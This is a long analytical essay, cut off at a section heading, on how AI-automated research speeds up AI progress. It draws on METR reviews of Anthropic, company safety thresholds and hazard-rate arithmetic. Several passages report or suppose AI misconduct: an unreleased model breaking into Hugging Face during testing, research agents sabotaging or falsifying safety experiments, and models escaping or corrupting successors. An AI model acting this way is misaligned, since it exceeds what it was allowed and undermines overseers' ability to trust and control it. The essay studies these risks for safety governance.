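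The gap between what the developers believed and what happened still matters because most evidence from inside AI companies is what employees believe. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examines this survey in detail.

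The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Even if all 16 chose it, the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the other 11 in the same way. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic had counted this person in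 its report among those who thought the model fell short. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant flaw, but it dropped the criticism from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It opened with a statement that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the company's next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the sample size to be smaller problems.

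METR's more basic objection is that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration, which would be true even if the survey were perfect. Suppose AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose the direction of the research. The research would not be fully automated, but progress might be far faster. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields of research, though it thought the assumption was probably right.

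METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, data on how staff used it and capability scores, which METR found reassuring but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. This is an uncomfortable basis for a safety case, because much of the decisive evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model.

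Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time the company did not follow up, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

In a larger poll in March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate of about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which should exclude some of the extra low-value work and so makes the figure more useful for estimating m than the code counts. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains.

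### Trends in capability

The most direct approach is to plot capability against time and see whether the line gets steeper. A single test is no use for this, because models go from failing it to saturating it within a couple of years. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by linking many tests through item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and it finds the values that best fit the known scores:

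expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here the parameter *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Anthropic fits one straight line to its best models up to some date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means a year now brings as many index points as two years did before. The ratio would equal m if AI had contributed nothing in the earlier period and nothing else had changed since, but neither condition holds.

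When Anthropic added Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the break point. Each trend line was fitted to only a few models. Few tests were also hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable choice of tests would have changed its score.

Even the low end was close to a doubling, so the cause of the jump was important. Anthropic argued that AI was not responsible. It had interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify, and they had made those advances without much help from AI. The models they had at the time were also older and weaker than Mythos Preview. Staff credited Mythos Preview with major discoveries in its first weeks of use, but on inspection each contribution was real but smaller than they had first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably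 carried out a plan that a person had written.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that they were the evidence it could least support in public, because the details of the research were sensitive. The point about older models is sound, but it means that the index lags. A steeper line up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, and the effect of Mythos Preview on research would appear only in later ones.

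The next data point, Claude Opus 4.7, favoured Anthropic's explanation. It fell on the trend from before Mythos Preview, as expected if Mythos Preview's gain was a one-off, for example from a larger model. But this is weak evidence either way, because Opus 4.7 is only one model and belonged to a different class.

By August Anthropic had changed its view. Its Risk Report, which covered the period to 15 July, said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought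 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It matters only because Anthropic uses a doubling due to AI as an early-warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

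The August report also showed a weakness of the AECI. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on that index, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress, but 12.5 points above it on CoBench. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. If so, a broad index will understate the kind of progress that speeds up AI research.

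METR then made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed-up at one company, published in November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The main results, as set out in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, are these:

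- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.
- The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.
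- AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The last point partly supports Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since much of the work behind that model must have happened around then. It also suggests that AI's share has grown since. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, one of the most obvious alternative explanations.

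Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions and share its broad conclusions. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, though full publication would probably not have settled the question either.

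An analyst could also track a model's perplexity instead of its test scores. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and, unlike scores on ordinary tests, does not saturate.

But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a perplexity trend could stay flat while research sped up.

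### What range of m the evidence allows

METR's doubling is not yet an estimate of m. Part of the acceleration has other causes, and AI was already giving some help in the period that METR compares against. Let g be the present pace relative to that earlier period, s the share of the increase that is due to AI, and b the multiplier that AI was already providing. If the contributions simply add up, then

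m = g / (1/b + (1 − s)(g − 1))

The denominator is Anthropic's current pace if it had no AI. With g = 2, s = 0.8 and no earlier AI help (b = 1), it is 1.2, so m is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table keeps s at 0.8 and uses the other values of g that METR mentions. The value b = 1.1 for earlier AI help is an assumption.

| Present pace relative to earlier period (g) | m with no earlier AI help | m with an earlier multiplier of 1.1 |
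|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The share of the speed-up due to AI matters about as much as the pace itself. If the pace doubled and AI caused half of the increase, m would be 1.3, and if AI caused all of it, m would be 2 (again assuming no earlier help from AI).

A reasonable range for m at Anthropic in late 2026 is therefore about 1.2 to 2.3, with a central value near 1.7. Redwood Research's formula gave 1.75 if everyone's work really is four times faster, which is consistent with this range, although staff probably overestimate their uplift. An m of exactly 1 is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, as is an m of 4 or more, which would require AI to help research far more than either Anthropic or METR could find.

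This range applies to progress on well-specified tasks, and m could be much lower for abilities that depend on messy work or physical experiments. The range also describes only one company. The 1.4 for all developers is not a measurement of the rest of the industry, and no other AI company has published an assessment of comparable depth.

For a three-year risk estimate, 1.7 works better as a starting value than as an average. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, so holding m at its present level would probably understate future progress.

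## Counting it as one capability among others

METR's figures describe the pace of a whole company, but AI developers' own safety rules mostly apply to one model at a time. A developer tests each new model for a list of dangerous capabilities. If the model crosses the threshold for one of them, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further. Research automation can be one of the capabilities on the list, alongside biological weapons and hacking, with its own tests and threshold.

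### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this:

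- The *leading indicator* is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The *lagging indicator* is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks.

These thresholds may not last. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising the framework in August, after an unreleased model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI still used the 2025 categories when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

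The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for accelerating and automating AI development. The acceleration level applies once developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The automation level applies to a model that could take over the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

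Anthropic's threshold, in version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), combines the two ideas. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if there were a "dramatic acceleration", with overall AI capabilities advancing at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. For an acceleration to count, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

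Anthropic has revised this threshold several times. Its policy used to have a lower one too, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached this lower threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The present policy has only the higher threshold. In April Anthropic clarified that "double" refers to capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.

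The July revision considers a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI systems doing research restore the old rate. The pace multiplier, m, is then 2. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the two effects may continue to cancel out and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway progress. A risk modeller estimating how much AI adds to the pace would still need the multiplier of 2.

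| Threshold | Ability | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as a good mid-career engineer for every researcher | – |
| OpenAI, Critical (either) | Superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | – | Substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Could replace any team that improves AI, at similar cost | – |
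| Anthropic (either) | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal pace, plausibly because of AI |

A company can test an ability before it uses the model, but it can observe a speed-up only once progress is already faster. Anthropic reduces the delay a little by also counting a doubling that it expects. OpenAI's High level doesn't fit either column well because it describes a productivity uplift, and Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how to convert uplift to m.

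The gap between twice and five times the normal pace is also larger than it looks. With the earlier even split between hardware and software, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as normal for a doubled pace and nine times as fast for a fivefold pace. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, researchers would have to work about 7 times as fast in the first case and 54 times as fast in the second. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not defined a generation of models in terms of effective compute.

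The consequences of reaching each level also differ between companies. At OpenAI, a High level of self-improvement capability calls for stronger security, mainly against theft of the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not specified these safeguards when it published the framework.

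Anthropic recommends that any developer past its threshold make a strong case that outsiders, including teams backed by the most capable states, can't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe; that malicious employees, including the chief executive, can't either; and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. But Anthropic doesn't unconditionally promise to meet this standard itself. It commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors can make such a case and it can't. Once it crosses the threshold, though, it must get an outside review when a Risk Report has significant redactions.

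### A risk, or a source of risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that can give rise to systemic risks. A separate list names the four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

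In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. The framework has tiers for the same four risks but no separate tier for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore treats research automation as a category of risk in the first document and as something that feeds into other risks in the second.

The European classification is more logical for an estimate. If research automation is a source of risk, its effect belongs in the entries for hacking, weapons and loss of control, where the harm would occur, and it needs no separate harm of its own. In practice, however, a developer can acknowledge the source in a paragraph and do nothing more, because no score on a research test has consequences by itself. Giving research automation its own entry solves that problem, but then it isn't obvious what number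 to put there.

### What the entry does to an estimate

If an analyst adds research automation to the worked example as one more pathway, the three-year probability stays at 4.9%. The research specialist does no harm directly, so its hazard rate is zero no matter how good the specialist is at AI research.

The analyst may think zero is wrong and enter a larger figure. A constant 0.1% a year raises the total to 5.2%, and 1% a year raises it to 7.7%. The test results give no reason to prefer either figure, since a score for fixing bugs in experiments does not convert into a yearly chance of catastrophe. The extra term would also add just as much risk in a world where every other capability was harmless, even though faster research could not make anything dangerous arrive sooner there.

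Sabotage by research agents should have a hazard rate, but Anthropic already puts it in a different row of its table, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. An analyst who also included it under research automation would count it twice.

The companies use their lists to choose safeguards, not to add up probabilities in this way. When several entries call for the same kind of safeguard, the strictest requirement applies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. A High rating for self-improvement would add no safeguards, because it requires only High-standard security, which the biology rating already requires. It also wouldn't change the other two ratings, even though a model that is good at AI research might make the next model much better at hacking.

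The natural defence is that the next model will get its own tests. If research automation makes hacking ability arrive sooner, a later cybersecurity test will detect it, and the developer never has to predict it. This is a good answer as long as testing keeps pace with progress. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Over six months in the worked example, the hazard rate grows 1.4-fold with normal progress, 1.8-fold if m is 1.7, and 5.7-fold if m is 5. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly higher risks than those it has already analysed, but this helps only after someone has noticed the difference.

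### Whether self-improvement meets OpenAI's own criteria

OpenAI has five criteria for a Tracked Category. Self-improvement meets some of them much more easily than others.

- *Plausible:* there must be a causal path from the capability to severe harm. There is one, if a path that runs through some other capability counts. OpenAI's version is that new abilities could emerge faster than its oversight can identify and deal with them.
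- *Measurable:* tests must closely track the potential for the severe harm. This is the weakest point. Astra faced five tests of research skill, including one on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments and one on training a small language model quickly. OpenAI concedes that the small training task doesn't show whether a model could design and run training at the largest scale. Even a perfect measure of research skill would leave the potential for harm depending on what the research produced.
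- *Severe:* the harm must involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Faster research doesn't cause such harm without a further step, but the systems it leads to might.
- *Net new:* the outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021. Self-improvement passes easily.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people must feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. An acceleration takes months, and a company can stop it by switching off its own research agents. It becomes much harder to reverse if the model escapes or someone steals it, or if competitors are accelerating too.

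OpenAI said it made self-improvement a separate category because the risk is plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable". It also described the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a tracked risk be measurable.

OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for areas that do not meet all five criteria. Some of these areas "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could, as they advance, weaken the safeguards against other risks. This describes research automation quite well. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked list because it did not fit the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unpersuasive, and OpenAI does seem to have read its criteria more generously for self-improvement than for persuasion.

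There is still a reasonable case for the generous reading. OpenAI measures Tracked Categories at each major release and prepares safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. For Research Categories, it mainly promises to develop threat models and tests. A strict reading could therefore leave research automation with weaker supervision than hacking because its harm is indirect.

### What a separate threshold is good for

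A threshold makes particular people responsible. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model for each category and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. It is harder to see who would be responsible for a multiplier on every other risk.

A threshold also lets a company test now whether a model can do certain things, without first settling whether automated research would make progress accelerate rapidly or stall. Participants in the CSET workshop could not agree on that question, and a company that had to answer it first might never act. OpenAI similarly describes its framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning the company's response.

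Thresholds can change what a company does, at least in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It restricted the model to more secure research environments and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. It released Astra with new safeguards on 3 September, so in this case a Critical finding disrupted work for weeks but did not halt it indefinitely.

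The same episode shows why this approach suits hacking better than research. In the week after the restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. But the amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That shift is acceptable if the risk is hacking, because the dangerous model is still running less. But restricting one model does much less to slow research when the laboratory can carry on with the others.

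### How late OpenAI's Critical threshold responds

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, sets out the main criticism of OpenAI's lagging indicator. If "several months" means six, progress has to run at five times the 2024 pace for half a year before the threshold is crossed. The critic puts this at roughly three years' worth of progress. The exact figure is 2.5 years, assuming the pace jumps from normal to fivefold immediately. If it instead climbs steadily over the preceding six months, those months add another 1.5 years' worth, for a total of four.

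In the worked example, the hazard rate would reach 2.8% a year after 2.5 years' worth of progress and 8% after four. OpenAI would then halt development, but it would already have the models that produced those hazard rates.

The critic adds that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or explained how to compare releases. Measurements of progress are also imprecise. The critic cites an Epoch AI estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress in pre-training (the first and largest stage of a language model's training), which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. No one outside OpenAI checks the result, either. For Astra, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested biological capabilities and the security company Irregular tested cyber capabilities, but the section on self-improvement contains only OpenAI's own evaluations.

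The best reply is that the lagging indicator is a backstop. Either indicator is enough for a Critical rating, so a superhuman research agent would trigger the halt before any speed-up had lasted for months. OpenAI also set the High threshold to give itself time to make significant progress on safety and security before a model became Critical. The Astra case shows that OpenAI can act on preliminary evidence.

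Waiting for a sustained speed-up also makes sense because a single jump can mislead. Claude Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed this to human research. A threshold triggered by every such jump would soon lose credibility.

This reply answers only part of the criticism. OpenAI has given no test for a superhuman research scientist, and the critic objects that by the time an agent is better than the best people, the warning comes too late. Research could also speed up greatly while people still chose its direction, which was METR's objection to Anthropic's focus on full automation. OpenAI has no threshold for that situation, which falls between every researcher having a good assistant and research moving five times as fast.

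Anthropic's doubling falls in this gap. A lower multiple also means that less progress happens while waiting for sustained evidence. Six months at twice the normal pace produces one year's worth of progress, compared with 2.5 years' worth at five times the normal pace. OpenAI could keep its requirement for sustained evidence and still respond much earlier by lowering the multiple.

The critic would prefer a halt when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. The critic thinks a good researcher working without AI would need about that long to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. This threshold is more concrete than OpenAI's wording, but nobody can measure it yet, because two months is about 350 working hours and METR's tasks were already near the limit of what they could measure at 16 hours.

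## Counting it as a multiplier on the other capabilities

The multiplier method gives research automation a hazard rate of zero and counts its effect as faster progress in every direct capability. This avoids the need for a yearly chance of catastrophe, which a separate entry for research automation would require and no test of research skill provides. The research specialist still does no harm itself, but it raises the estimate because the systems that can do harm arrive sooner.

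In the worked example, this only changes how fast c, the number of years' worth of normal progress, goes up. If t is the number of calendar years since the start, then

c = m × t

and the hazard rate is 0.005 × 2^(mt). Propensity, access and safeguards stay at their first-day levels, as before.

### Multiplying the pace and multiplying the risk

With m at 2, three calendar years contain six years' worth of progress, and the cumulative hazard is

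0.005 × (2⁶ − 1) / (2 ln 2) = 0.005 × 63 / (2 ln 2) = 0.227

The denominator has an extra 2 because AI spends half as long at each level of capability. The probability of loss of control is 1 − e^(−0.227), or 20.3%.

Doubling the pace raises the risk to about four times the 4.9% baseline, because the hazard rate grows exponentially with capability. By the end of the third year, the hazard rate is 32% a year instead of 4%, and that year alone contributes about three-quarters of the cumulative hazard. An analyst who took "twice as fast" to mean "twice as risky" would have estimated the risk at only 9.8%.

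How much a faster pace raises risk depends on the time horizon and the shape of the hazard curve. In this example, doubling the pace multiplies the cumulative hazard over T years by (2^T + 1)/2, which is 1.5 for one year, 2.5 for two and 4.5 for three. If the hazard rate rose by 0.5 percentage points with each year's worth of progress, rather than doubling, an m of 2 would raise the three-year probability from 3.7% to only 5.8%. The exponential curve is therefore the assumption that most needs defending, but it is hard to defend with data because there is no record of past losses of control to fit a curve to.

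The next table applies the method to values of m from about 1.2 to 2.3, the range that seemed reasonable for Anthropic in late 2026. It assumes that the whole industry moves at Anthropic's pace and that m stays constant for three years.

| m | Years' worth of progress in three years | Hazard rate at the end (per year) | Three-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4% | 4.9% |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 6% | 6.5% |
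| 1.7 | 5.1 | 17% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 32% | 20.3% |
| 2.3 | 6.9 | 60% | 31.0% |

The best available measurement of m therefore leaves the answer uncertain by a factor of nearly five. An analyst who is unsure of m should calculate the probability for each plausible value and average the results, rather than average the values of m first. If 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 are equally likely, the average probability is 16.9%, but the probability at the average m is 13.8%.

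All these figures compare risk over a fixed number of years. If we instead measure risk until AI reaches a fixed level of capability, the same formula makes faster progress look safer, because AI reaches that level sooner. But this ignores any protective work that needs the extra time slower progress would allow.

### Earlier dates and smaller margins

The most immediate use of m is to correct forecasts. Suppose a developer expects a model to reach its hacking threshold in 24 months at the normal pace. If m is 2, the wait is 12 months, and if m is 1.7, it is about 14. The developer can correct its forecasts for every other threshold in the same way, without deciding how research skill itself could cause a catastrophe. It can also do so long before AI fully automates research, because m can rise gradually.

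A safety margin measured in months shrinks in the same way. Suppose tests suggest that a dangerous capability is six months away, and the developer starts building a safeguard that takes four months. The safeguard is ready two months early at the normal pace of research, but if that pace doubles, the capability arrives after three months and the safeguard is a month late.

Many safeguards take much longer than four months. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. If AI progress ran at twice the normal pace, a developer would have to start preparing when the capability was still more than four years of normal progress away, and few people can forecast AI that far ahead with confidence.

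Defining the margin by capability instead of time only partly solves this problem. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so it grows threefold in six months. A developer could promise to act whenever a threshold is within a threefold increase in effective compute, which would cover the same amount of capability at any pace. But at twice the pace, that increase takes three months, while the safeguard still takes four months.

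The multiplier also increases the progress made between regular reports. If m is 2, the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports contain six to twelve months' worth of progress. A report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so just before the next one comes out, it can be seven months out of date. At m = 2, that is 14 months' worth of progress, enough to raise the hazard rate in the worked example 2.2-fold. Mowshowitz said of the August report that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "quite a while".

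Outside review adds more time. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says in a footnote that neither the report nor the review applies to that model. To keep the same amount of progress between reports as before, Anthropic would have to report every six weeks to three months, and reviewers would have to work twice as fast.

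### Multipliers in Anthropic's documents

Parts of the method already appear in Anthropic's published work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy justifies a threshold on automated research partly on the grounds that AI research alone could make all the other listed threats "develop very quickly". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government, states more explicitly that automated research "could further amplify" biological risk, cyber risk and the risk of loss of control.

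But Anthropic also lists automated research there as a fourth risk next to those three. That makes sense in a law, because regulators need to be able to ask companies about it directly. An analyst who added up estimates of all four, however, would probably count the amplification twice, once in the higher figures for the first three and again in the fourth.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses a multiplier differently, to judge how bad sabotage by an AI model would be. Sabotage may hurt nobody at the time. A model that falsifies a safety experiment, for example, is dangerous mainly because it makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report therefore expresses the size of the threat as a proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If sabotage raised that likelihood by 50%, say from 2% to 3%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected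 harm from the catastrophe at its original likelihood.

The 50% is an illustration, and it assumes the sabotage has happened. If the sabotage had a 10% chance of happening, it would add only 0.1 points to the 2%. The result also depends on the estimate for the later catastrophe. Anthropic takes its examples from the report's section on automated research, where it writes that the stakes could be several times those of any other threat the report covers, and that its staff have no consensus on the likelihood. An increase of half that likelihood is just as uncertain.

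A proportional increase works fairly well for sabotage, because a hidden flaw could raise the danger whenever the critical moment comes. It works less well for research automation, because the right percentage depends on the time horizon. At m = 2 in the worked example, the cumulative hazard rises by 50% over one year and by 350% over three.

Under the heading "acceleration dynamics", Anthropic also considers how it speeds up other AI developers. They can train their models on Claude's outputs (distillation), which breaks Anthropic's terms of service. They can also learn from leaks or by studying Claude, and Anthropic's commercial success draws more investment and computing power into the whole industry. Anthropic calls these effects "inherently difficult to quantify" and presents them as a caveat to its findings of low risk in all the other sections. According to Mowshowitz, the August report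 has a similar section, which also mentions that other developers use Claude in their own AI research. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this is having a large effect on OpenAI.

A caveat to every finding is in effect a multiplier without a value. Any value would be rough, but without one readers can't tell whether the effect is worth worrying about. In the worked example, a pace 10% faster than normal raises the three-year probability from 4.9% to 5.6%, which would hardly change a rating of "low". A pace 50% faster raises it to 9.9%, which might change the rating. Even saying that the speedup is probably closer to 10% than to 50% would be useful.

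There is also a more basic reason m has little effect on Anthropic's ratings. Mowshowitz notes that the August report covers misalignment risks only from present models, including the ways they could corrupt later ones. The pace of progress hardly matters to such an assessment, just as the hazard rate on the first day of the worked example is 0.5% a year whether m is 1 or 5.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, although it also reported signs that research was speeding up. A multiplier can only change an estimate of future risk, so an analyst who wants to use one first has to choose the period the estimate covers.

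### Counting AI's help twice

An analyst can easily apply m to a forecast that already includes it. The normal pace in the worked example excludes AI's help, but in practice an analyst would probably estimate that pace from recent data, and AI was already helping with research for part of the period those data cover.

Suppose AI made progress 1.3 times as fast, on average, during the years in the data. The fitted trend then already contains the 1.3. If m is now 2, the analyst should speed up the trend by only

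2 / 1.3 = 1.54

The cumulative hazard over three years is then 0.110, which lowers the probability from 20.3% to 10.4%. Overstating the pace by 30% roughly doubled the estimate because the error compounds along with the hazard.

AI help still makes AI research progress twice as fast as it otherwise would. Without that help, the hazard rate in this version would double only every 1.3 years, and the three-year probability would be 3.6%. If AI helped as much as it did on average in the past, the probability would be 4.9%. At the present level of help it is 10.4%, so automated research adds about 7 percentage points in total.

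An analyst can bring AI's help into the model by accident in several ways:

- *Recent trends.* The doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen from about seven months to about four. An analyst who starts from four months and then applies an m of 1.7 gets a doubling every 2.4 months. But the fall from seven to four is already a speed-up of 1.75. If AI caused most of it, the analyst has counted nearly the whole effect twice.
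- *Expert forecasts.* Someone who expects a dangerous capability in 2028 has probably allowed for AI speeding up the research. Dividing the remaining time by m would bring the date forward a second time. It helps to ask the same person for another date, on the assumption that AI does no research.
- *Other entries in the model.* If the list of pathways already has an entry for faster research, the analyst should remove it when introducing m. Sabotage by research agents should stay, because it has a hazard rate of its own.

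The obvious remedy is to fit the trend to a period when AI did little research. At Anthropic, code output per engineer began to climb only in 2025, so AI's contribution to research should have had little effect on earlier data. But older data are less representative of current development, because companies have since changed how they train models and how much computing power they use.

Comparing each new model with the latest trend is riskier. Anthropic wrote that the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 were "on the expected trendline of improvement". If AI helped build the earlier models on that line, a new model on it suggests that AI's contribution has not changed much, but the contribution could still be large. A gradual acceleration could also go unnoticed. If progress became 15% faster with each generation of models, and a developer compared each generation only with the one before, the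 pace would double in five generations without any comparison showing more than a 15% increase.

AI's help can also fail to show up at all in a straight trend. In February Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year or so. AI might have contributed very little in that time, or it might have made up for a slowdown as discoveries became harder to find. In the second case an analyst could extend the trend without correcting for m, but only by assuming that AI's help will keep growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

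An analyst can also correct too much. Suppose the analyst fits the baseline to the earlier period in METR's November comparison and wants the total risk. The right multiplier is then the full doubling METR found, whatever caused it, which gives a risk of 20.3%.

To find out how much of the 20.3% probability is due to automated research, the analyst has to compare it with the probability at the pace Anthropic would have today without AI. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the increase in pace. If so, and if AI gave no help earlier, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier one, and the probability would be 6.5%. Automated research would then account for about 14 of the 20.3 percentage points. Using m alone to forecast the total would leave out whatever caused the other fifth of the speed-up.

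### One multiplier for unequal capabilities

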